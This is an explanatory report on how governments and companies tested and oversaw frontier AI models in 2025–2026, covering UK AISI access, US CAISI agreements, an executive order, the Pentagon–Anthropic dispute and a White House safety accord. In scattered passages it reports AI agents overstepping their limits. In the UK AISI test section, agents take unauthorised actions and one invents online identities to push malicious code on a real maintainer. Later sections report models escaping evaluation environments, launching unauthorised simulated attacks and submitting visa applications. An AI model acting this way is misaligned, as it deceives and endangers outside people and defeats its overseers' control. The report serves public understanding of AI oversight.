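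The campaign group PauseAI UK published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, Google's AI division. Sixty British parliamentarians had signed the letter when it was published, and it now lists 63. The signatories accused the company of failing to honour the Seoul commitments, particularly paragraph VIII. They asked it to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with dates.

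Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made in Seoul, and that its models undergo rigorous checks "including by UK AISI".

The commitments support only part of the accusation. Under paragraph I, a company must assess a model's risks before deploying it and should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google said it had run its own tests before release, and the letter contains no evidence against this. Paragraph I allowed Google to bring in outside evaluators later.

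It is also hard to call the late model card a breach of the text. The signatories promised to "publicly report" what their models can do, but they accepted no deadline. Tulsee Doshi, who runs the Gemini product, said Google would publish a card when the model left its experimental stage. This is a poor excuse for a model already open to hundreds of millions of people, and the parliamentarians were right that most people would call such a model deployed. But the text doesn't define deployment, and even on their definition it sets no date for the report.

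Google's position is weakest on paragraph VIII, which requires a company to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks of its models. The words "if at all" mean that a company owes an answer even when no government was involved. *Fortune* asked in April whether British or American government testers had received the model, and Google didn't answer. In the model card of 28 April, Google mentioned outside testers but didn't reveal whether any worked for a government. It confirmed UK AISI's role five months after release, once the letter had drawn attention to it. Google could argue that paragraph VIII requires only a general description of its process, not a list for each model. On the more natural reading, it didn't keep its promise during those five months.

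Google did not break the Seoul commitments by giving UK AISI the model late, because Britain isn't its home government. But before the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed to give UK AISI pre-release access to their latest advanced models, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*. By its own account, Google did not provide this access for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The parliamentarians could have made a stronger case by citing this earlier promise, but their letter doesn't mention it.

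They also asked little about the United States, even though its government is the one with which Google is most clearly expected to share unpublished findings under paragraph VII. In August, Google named UK AISI and three private testing firms, but its reported answers did not make clear whether the American institute had seen the model.

OpenAI was also late, publishing the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, and xAI had published none for Grok 4 by the end of August. TIME mentions no penalty beyond criticism for any of the companies. During the 2024 election campaign, Peter Kyle, who later became the British technology secretary, said he would "require" leading developers to share their safety tests. But by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for a law.

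### How UK AISI gets access without a legal power

UK AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute relies on developers' goodwill. American testers have no statutory power either, according to The Next Web.

The British government described the Bletchley arrangement more loosely than the Ada Lovelace Institute did. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that leading companies had agreed "to work with governments to collaborate on testing" the next generation of models. That wording doesn't specify when a company must provide a model or in what form.

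Separate arrangements with individual companies have since filled some of the gap. The AI Security Institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. The British institute described "ongoing voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2025, announced a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind that December, and began working with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards in May 2026.

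Besides finished models, UK AISI receives versions that the developer might still change, such as the pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic gave it. The institute has also run models with the developers' cyber filters switched off, which can be risky. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, eWeek reports. Seventeen of the actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. UK AISI, which disclosed the incident itself, found no resulting harm.

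In its 2024 statement, the AI Safety Institute said it aims to publish "a select portion" of its test results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that developers can't prepare for the tests. It doesn't test every model, and chooses partly by how much computing power was used in training and how many people will be able to use the model. It declares no model "safe", describes itself as "not a regulator", and leaves the release decision to the company. After its first year, the institute added that its tests were not "government safety certificates".

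These terms don't specify who decides that a finding is proprietary, or whether a developer may read a report before publication or ask for cuts. A company probably gets a chance to comment, since the testers need to know what it regards as a trade secret. A right to block unwelcome findings would be much more serious, because published results would then make models look safer than they are. UK AISI publishes some findings that embarrass its partners. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. A general veto is therefore unlikely, though outsiders can't tell what the institute has left out.

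Companies benefit from letting UK AISI test their models before release, because they can learn about flaws before criminals exploit them. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, also sees cooperation as part of an attempt to prevent strict British and American rules.

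### What the tests of Claude Mythos Preview found

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute had tested the model's hacking ability before deployment and published its results that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, estimated to take a person 20 hours. It was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a separate simulation involving industrial equipment.

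Anthropic then supplied a newer version of the same model. It completed the company simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

The rise from 3 to 6 successes in ten attempts could be luck, since 3 successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). The newer version's success on the industrial simulation is better evidence that the model had improved. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against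 well-defended ones.

These test results are useful because an official can see the number of attempts, compare the model with its rivals and read the reasons for caution. UK AISI had to revise its estimate within weeks, although Anthropic had not released a new model, so a government that wants current knowledge needs continuing access rather than a single test before release. Neither UK AISI post reports whether Anthropic changed its safeguards or its release plans because of the findings.

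### Access under pressure in late 2026

In September 2026, Politico reported, citing anonymous sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the American government had tested them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that UK AISI confirmed part of this account in a letter that month. According to the letter, Anthropic had said when it released Mythos 5.1 that only organisations in the United States could use it.

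The request fits President Trump's June order. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the order as offering an "exclusive US-government preview". The Seoul text had also listed home governments first among the trusted actors, but it set no order in which those actors should receive anything.

On 12 October, Narayan announced that Britain had secured access to the latest generation of models and that UK AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited several weeks of talks with Washington and the developers, including a meeting the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. Accounts differ on how much access Britain had lost. Narayan spoke of working to "retain" it, while Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that testing had "resumed" after the Trump administration blocked it. Ministers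 never confirmed a wider loss, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The announcement didn't list all the models under test, so it doesn't show whether British testers ever received Mythos 5.1.

Narayan said that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In July he had already declined to rule out legislation. On 18 November *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten gaps in British policy.

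A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. This would have helped with a company that was merely slow, as Google was in 2025. It would work less well against a request from the White House, because an American developer would have to choose between delaying its British launch and defying its own government.

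## United States testing agreements before release, 2024 to 2026

The White House reportedly wanted to put American tests ahead of Britain's. The American tests take place under agreements between individual developers and CAISI, which is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI signed its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and had five by May 2026. No statute requires developers to sign one. But the federal government also buys AI models and controls their export, and in 2026 it used both powers against Anthropic.

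### From two agreements to five

On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* says the aim was to reflect the administration's priorities.

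Neither account gives the old terms or the new ones, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic now hand over more than they did in 2024. One stated purpose of the agreements, showing officials how the United States stands in the international AI competition, has little to do with safety. The tests seem to have changed less. According to Tom's Hardware, CAISI still mainly looks at cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, as it did before the Trump administration renamed it.

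Tom's Hardware also wrote that every major American frontier lab was now taking part. That claim leaves out Meta, which signed the White House commitments in 2023 and attended the August 2026 meeting on the administration's new testing framework.

CAISI changed directors shortly before the May announcement. Collin Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company to become director. Chris Fall replaced him. Developers trust CAISI with unreleased products, so they need it to treat every developer alike. Burns's removal suggests that a dispute with one developer affected who ran CAISI.

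### How an evaluation works

NIST's release doesn't follow any one model through testing, but it describes enough to reconstruct the main steps.

1. The developer supplies a model, often before the public can use it and frequently with its safeguards reduced or removed.
2. Evaluators test the abilities that matter to national security. Staff from other agencies may join in, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.
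3. Experts from several agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.
4. The developer hears enough about the results to make what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements".
5. The developer decides what to change and when to release the model.

Developers reduce the safeguards because officials need to know what the model can do once someone gets round them. Suppose, in a hypothetical test, that evaluators ask a model 100 questions about making a nerve agent, and it gives useful answers to 2 with its safeguards on and 70 with them off. The first figure shows how well the safeguards held up against the methods the evaluators tried, and the second shows how much a criminal would gain by defeating the safeguards or stealing the model. CAISI needs both versions of the model to get both figures. Microsoft's agreement seems to cover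 both kinds of test. In Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, said the work would test its frontier models and "assess safeguards".

NIST doesn't explain why some testing has to be classified. The most likely reason is that the correct answer to a question about weapons can be secret, so evaluators can't grade the model's answers on a company's ordinary servers. If so, a developer's staff without security clearance may not be able to see all the results for their own model.

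NIST's November 2024 announcement of the taskforce listed members from the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department and its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. The May 2026 release doesn't list the current members or the officials who read the findings. The Defense Department also buys AI models, so its staff could learn about a supplier from a test. The agreements may restrict how departments use findings, but the release doesn't mention any such restriction. It doesn't mention customer data either, and none of these five steps requires it.

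CAISI has not announced any power to stop a release. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that officials "are not blocking releases", though their reviews could affect how and when a model comes out. A developer that learns of a serious flaw a week before launch may well wait, especially if it knows officials have seen the same result.

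The government can also act outside the agreements. In June 2026 it put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which in effect took them off the market, and then worked with the company on security before they returned. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes these events but doesn't link them to a CAISI finding. An official alarmed enough by a test result could presumably ask for similar controls.

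By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since August 2024. Some were of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased, and others may have been of models already on sale, because the agreements cover those too. Few can have come under the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, which NIST announced the same day as the total.

NIST doesn't list the evaluations. Outsiders can identify only a few, including the two that CAISI ran with its British counterpart in late 2024, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and its tests of Chinese models. For most of the others, the public doesn't know which model CAISI tested, what it found or whether the developer changed anything. Some secrecy is unavoidable before a developer announces a model, but it is harder to justify once millions of people are using the model.

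### The order of 2 June 2026

Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that on the day of the May agreements the White House was already considering an executive order to give the government a role in vetting all new models. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to models but no power to block their release. The White House had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its early plans the week before.

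President Trump withdrew one version of the order amid concerns that it could make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, chose first access without a veto. It set up the following process:

1. Agencies including the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NIST would write a voluntary framework within 60 days, by 1 August.
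2. The NSA would run classified benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to measure a model's hacking ability.
3. A developer could work with the government to find out whether a model still under development was a "covered frontier model".
4. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received it.

The partners get access next because the order is mainly about defence against hackers. A bank or power company that gets a strong hacking model early can use it to find and fix its own weaknesses. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* quotes the stated aim of strengthening "the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". The order also creates a clearinghouse for cybersecurity information and tells the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting AI-assisted hacking, according to Rubin,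 Gass and colleagues (2026), in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.

Several news reports place the 30 days before public release, but BGR places them before release to the trusted partners, in which case the public could wait longer than a month. Thirty days is the maximum, and none of these accounts mentions a minimum, so a developer that gave officials the model for two days would apparently still be taking part. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14. The signed version also added the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, to the officials who must be consulted.

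The order authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a developer can ignore the framework and release its model without breaking the order. This rules out approval like that of the FDA, which must approve new medicines before companies can sell them. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI".

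The order also leaves the relationship between the NSA and CAISI unsettled. NIST calls CAISI the industry's primary point of contact in government for testing, but the order gives the classified benchmarks to the NSA. Before the order existed, Tom's Hardware wrote that it was unclear how the voluntary agreements would interact with a formal review. CAISI's tests include biological and chemical risks, while the order's benchmarks measure hacking, so a model that was unusually good at biology but poor at hacking might fall outside the order.

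### The framework of August 2026

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but it didn't publish the text or say when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft. Axios doesn't report what they asked for or whether the administration changed anything in response, so there is no evidence that they wrote any of it. Still, these three developers, which the framework is likely to cover, could comment on a draft that most of their competitors hadn't seen.

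The next day, officials reviewed the framework with Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms. Forlini was unsure whether the companies saw the final text, because people at the meeting were still discussing a draft. Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which cites unnamed people briefed on that day's meetings.

| Subject | What Axios' sources said | What remained unclear |
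|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | What counts as "state-of-the-art" or as a national security risk |
| Open models | Excluded, with a statement that nothing in the framework restricts them after release | Why the framework exempts them |
| Timing | Up to 30 days, with a model as close as possible to the public version | What happens if the developer changes it afterwards |
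| Security | High-security storage, limits on which employees have access, detailed access logs | Who inspects the logs |
| Reviewers | Officials from several parts of the administration | Which office, if any, has the final say |
| Trusted partners | The framework provides for them | Who they are, and whether foreign governments qualify |

The preference for nearly finished models corrects one weakness in pre-release testing, since officials will be judging something close to what the public gets, but it leaves little time to fix a serious problem. A developer that has already scheduled a launch has to weigh the drawbacks of delaying it against a finding it may consider uncertain.

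An open model is one whose weights anyone can download. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption, so it is one of the better-attested parts of the framework. The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds. If officials find a flaw in a closed model after release, the developer can repair it or switch the model off. A developer can't take back an open model once people have downloaded it, so a test could prevent harm only before release.

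The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy. The administration can't make a foreign developer wait 30 days before posting its weights online, and delaying American open models would give foreign ones an advantage. But American developers of closed models now face a review that their open competitors avoid. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), some experts fear this makes competition unfair.

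The White House had still not published the framework's text on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared, or in October, when Conner wrote about the questions it left open. It is also unclear who has used the framework. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the White House announced no agreements with companies after the August meeting. Government reviewers worked closely with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given them its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Both reviews took place before the administration finished the framework, so they show that the companies were willing to cooperate without it.

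### The argument over secrecy

Testing needs some confidentiality. A developer is unlikely to hand over a model with its safeguards off, or to talk frankly about what went wrong in training, if it expects competitors to read the results. Some findings would also be dangerous to publish. If evaluators discovered that a model could break into a common type of industrial controller, a detailed report would help attackers until the manufacturer fixed the flaw.

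A similar argument applies to the order's threshold for covered models, which is classified. If the exact threshold were public, developers could tune a model to score just below it, and foreign intelligence services could learn which abilities worry the United States most. The order does let officials share the threshold with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

These reasons don't apply to the whole framework, which the order doesn't classify. An official told Axios that the White House wasn't going to "broadcast" information just because it was unclassified. The official was asserting a right to withhold the text but gave no reason for doing so. Forlini couldn't determine whether the administration was concerned about national security or wanted to avoid comment from outside experts.

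The companies have mostly defended testing rather than secrecy. Crampton said that well-constructed tests show whether Microsoft's systems work as intended and help it stay ahead of risks such as AI-driven cyberattacks. Confidentiality benefits large developers by protecting trade secrets and keeping embarrassing results out of the news. But developers also want to know early whether the framework will cover a model they are building, which is much easier for those the White House invites to its meetings.

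Smaller developers have more reason to object. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that critics fear the government may be "quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race". A small firm that can't read the rules can't prepare for a review or estimate how long it would delay a launch. The objection is weaker if, as Axios' sources expect, the framework leaves out many companies with less advanced systems. But even those companies would benefit from knowing how capable a model must be before the rules apply.

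Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI so that people can see and question its work, and she is a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would set up a civilian-led federal system. Her proposal goes further than publishing the rules, because an intelligence agency that published them would still do most of its work out of sight.

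The research institute Data & Society made a broader criticism in *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight*, a response to the earlier plans for a working group of officials and executives. It objected that the group would leave out independent researchers, labour representatives and the communities that AI affects. It also argued that laboratory tests of a few frontier models would miss harms that appear only once people use a system, and cited a CAISI report on the importance of monitoring models after release. CAISI's agreements allow assessments after release, but the public can't see how many CAISI has carried out.

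Secrecy also makes it hard to check what either side says about a test. A developer could announce that the government had tested its new model, and customers might take this as approval even if the evaluators had found serious problems. An official could tell reporters that a disfavoured company's model was too dangerous to release, and the company might be unable to publish the evidence against the claim. Neither is known to have happened, but Burns's removal is one reason to take the second possibility seriously.

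The government could reduce both risks without publishing anything dangerous. For each model on the market, it could publish the testing dates, the subjects covered, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the developer made changes before release. UK AISI already goes further by publishing some of its scores.

The American agencies have also written openly about related work. In autumn 2026, NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that get around their operators' controls during training or testing. (By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the recommended steps include notifying the government. A procedure for reviewing models before release isn't obviously more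 sensitive than one for handling agents that escape their limits.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to their use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. After talks broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in late February that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He issued the formal determination on 3 March.

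The designation ends Anthropic's own contracts and also lets the department tell other contractors to stop using Claude in their work for the military. A software firm that uses Claude to write code for a Pentagon project might have to find another supplier or risk losing the project.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the two laws define supply-chain risk differently, which helps explain why Anthropic won one case and lost the other. FASCSA is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

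| | Title 10, section 3252 | FASCSA, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government by two votes to one |
| Does the law require bad intent? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
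| Why the government acted | To retaliate for Anthropic's public statements | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Position in mid-November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation upheld; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

*Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the California judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. The D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because the case involved national security. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court accepted the government's evidence of two problems. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it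 declined to answer, and the company had said that its terms of use did not allow a possible military operation. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

That concern would be a good reason for an army to buy a different model, but it is a weaker reason for a designation that also affects other contractors. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate ClaudeGov, the government version of the model, after deployment. The department also kept using ClaudeGov after calling it a risk. The majority thought this use too limited to matter. The law firm plainly dislikes the ruling, but its point about continued use is hard to answer, because a department that thought the danger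 urgent would normally have stopped using it.

In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, supported the company in a filing of 20 October. They argued that Hegseth had announced his decision before carrying out the review the law requires, and that no developer could keep its safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation. The majority had accepted that the department skipped some required procedures, but considered the error harmless.

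On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts rarely grant rehearings, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably hear this case, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, though the split vote and the conflicting California decision also improve Anthropic's chances.

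### How voluntary the testing agreements are

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how the military could use a model, not about testing, which Anthropic had accepted since 2024. The company renegotiated its CAISI agreement while it was suing another part of the government. The designation is therefore poor evidence that officials forced any developer to accept tests.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives other developers an idea of what might follow a refusal. Under the court's reading of the law, the Pentagon may exclude a supplier that meant no harm, and may do so after the supplier turns down a contract term. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026), the government could use the law against other American companies whose restrictions interfere with its operations. A developer that refused pre-release testing would be in a somewhat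 different position, because it wouldn't be limiting how the military could use its model. Officials might still argue that they can't rely on a model they haven't examined, and the court's deference on national security would help them.

This threat matters most to companies with large government businesses, such as Microsoft. Export controls can hurt any developer because they can also interrupt sales to private customers. As with the company-specific penalty in the example of developers A and B, a developer that expects to be the only one punished for refusing has good reason to cooperate whatever its rivals do.

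Evidence also suggests that companies want the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements in 2024, before the designation or the export controls. Microsoft announced a similar agreement in May 2026 with UK AISI, which has no power to demand Microsoft's models. Testing lets developers learn about flaws before release and tell customers that the government has examined their models.

Lawyers advising the industry nevertheless do not treat the June framework as purely voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form", and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) tells developers that participation "may become an industry norm". None of the five developers with CAISI agreements appears to have declined a review, which would show whether a developer that refuses keeps its government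 contracts and its freedom to export.

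## Two pledges of late 2026: the White House accord and the Dumfries House Principles

Under the testing agreements, government evaluators test models themselves, but two texts from late 2026 leave the checking to the companies. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page accord on how the companies would monitor their own models. On 4 December, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published ten principles for AI it had drafted after King Charles met industry leaders in Scotland.

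### What the six companies signed

Reports used two names for the September text, and both are correct. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) gives "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" as the title and "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" as the subtitle. "Super intelligence" here means AI. In an executive order he signed the same day, President Trump told federal agencies to adopt the term, which for now has the same legal definition as artificial intelligence.

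Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments, and Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI, so not signing is poor evidence that a company won't cooperate with officials.

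The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, from a conservative news site, quotes the accord at length. It sets out four "layers of controls and audits" for each company:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways".
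2. An internal team with the authority to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the other three layers, receives their reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices.

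Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that companies "should" adopt the four layers, which sounds like advice. But the signatories also declare that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it. Together, the two statements amount to a promise, though it originally had no dates.

The accord's first layer of controls should operate while a company is still training a model, a stage the August testing framework mostly misses because it shows officials a nearly finished model. Several of the year's incidents began in testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* mentions four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got from evaluation environments into other organisations' systems, and similar disclosures from Meta and OpenAI.

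The auditor has to assess only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose a company sets an alarm to go off when a model in training makes ten unauthorised attempts to reach the internet. An auditor could confirm that the alarm goes off at the tenth attempt without asking whether it should have gone off at the first. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, similarly complained that companies can "define what counts as safety", in comments that MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) took from the BBC.

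### Who receives the auditor's findings

The findings go to the board committee. None of the four layers requires a company to publish them or send them to the government, and none mentions customer data. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that the accord creates no penalties or certification scheme and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. Officials would have to ask for an auditor's report, and a company could refuse without breaking its promise. The 2023 signatories had at least agreed to "work toward" sharing information with governments.

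Reporting to the board still has some value. Managers who want to launch a model on schedule may find it harder to suppress a warning that independent directors have already read. The directors also have reason to act, because shareholders may sue them if they ignore a written warning and the company suffers. Arnold & Porter's lawyers also think that such voluntary commitments can shape what courts and regulators consider reasonable, even for companies that didn't sign. A developer that released a harmful model without an outside audit might have to explain why it skipped a step that six of its competitors called critical.

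National Law Review compares the arrangement to the independent audits that banks and public companies already undergo. A public company's auditor follows established standards, and investors can read its opinion in the annual report. But the accord has no common testing method and no government-appointed auditor, Kumari writes in *US AI accord*. Only the directors are sure to see the result.

### The task force and its deadlines

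On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run its working group on the accord, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The June order also gave a role to an intelligence agency, the NSA.

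The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until mid-February 2027 to work out how the government should handle AI. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, it asked the president's science advisers to report on three kinds of risk. One is "model control and accountability", the subject of the accord. The task force didn't discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

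Officials may learn more from a separate plan. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and a vice chair of the force, is to build a system through which developers warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). The force's leaders have told companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification". Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. Their statement isn't a rule, though, and it isn't clear what would happen to a developer that reported late. The planned system is also for incidents, so it might not cover a weak control that an auditor found before it failed.

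On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates for the four layers. According to LaCasse, the companies should have their internal teams and outside evaluators in place by 31 December 2026, and their internal controls and board committees by 31 January 2027.

LaCasse calls these deadlines binding, whereas Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding". "Binding" seems too strong, because *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that companies face no penalty for missing the dates, and LaCasse himself writes that the consequences are unknown.

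The order of the deadlines is also odd. A company could hire its auditor on time but not have finished controls for the auditor to assess, or a committee to receive the report, until a month later. This may not matter much to Anthropic or OpenAI, which already have extensive safety teams, but a company with less in place would be asking its auditor to assess controls it was still building.

It isn't yet clear which signatories have all four layers in place. Anthropic announced in mid-September that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman expressed interest in a similar arrangement. Anthropic's announcement came about two weeks before the accord, so it isn't evidence that signing changed the company's plans.

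### The limits of outside evaluation

The accord relies heavily on outside evaluators, many of whom openly acknowledge weaknesses in their work. In interviews with NPR after the White House meeting, several raised concerns about how much time companies give them, how independent they are, and how well tests predict how a model will behave in use.

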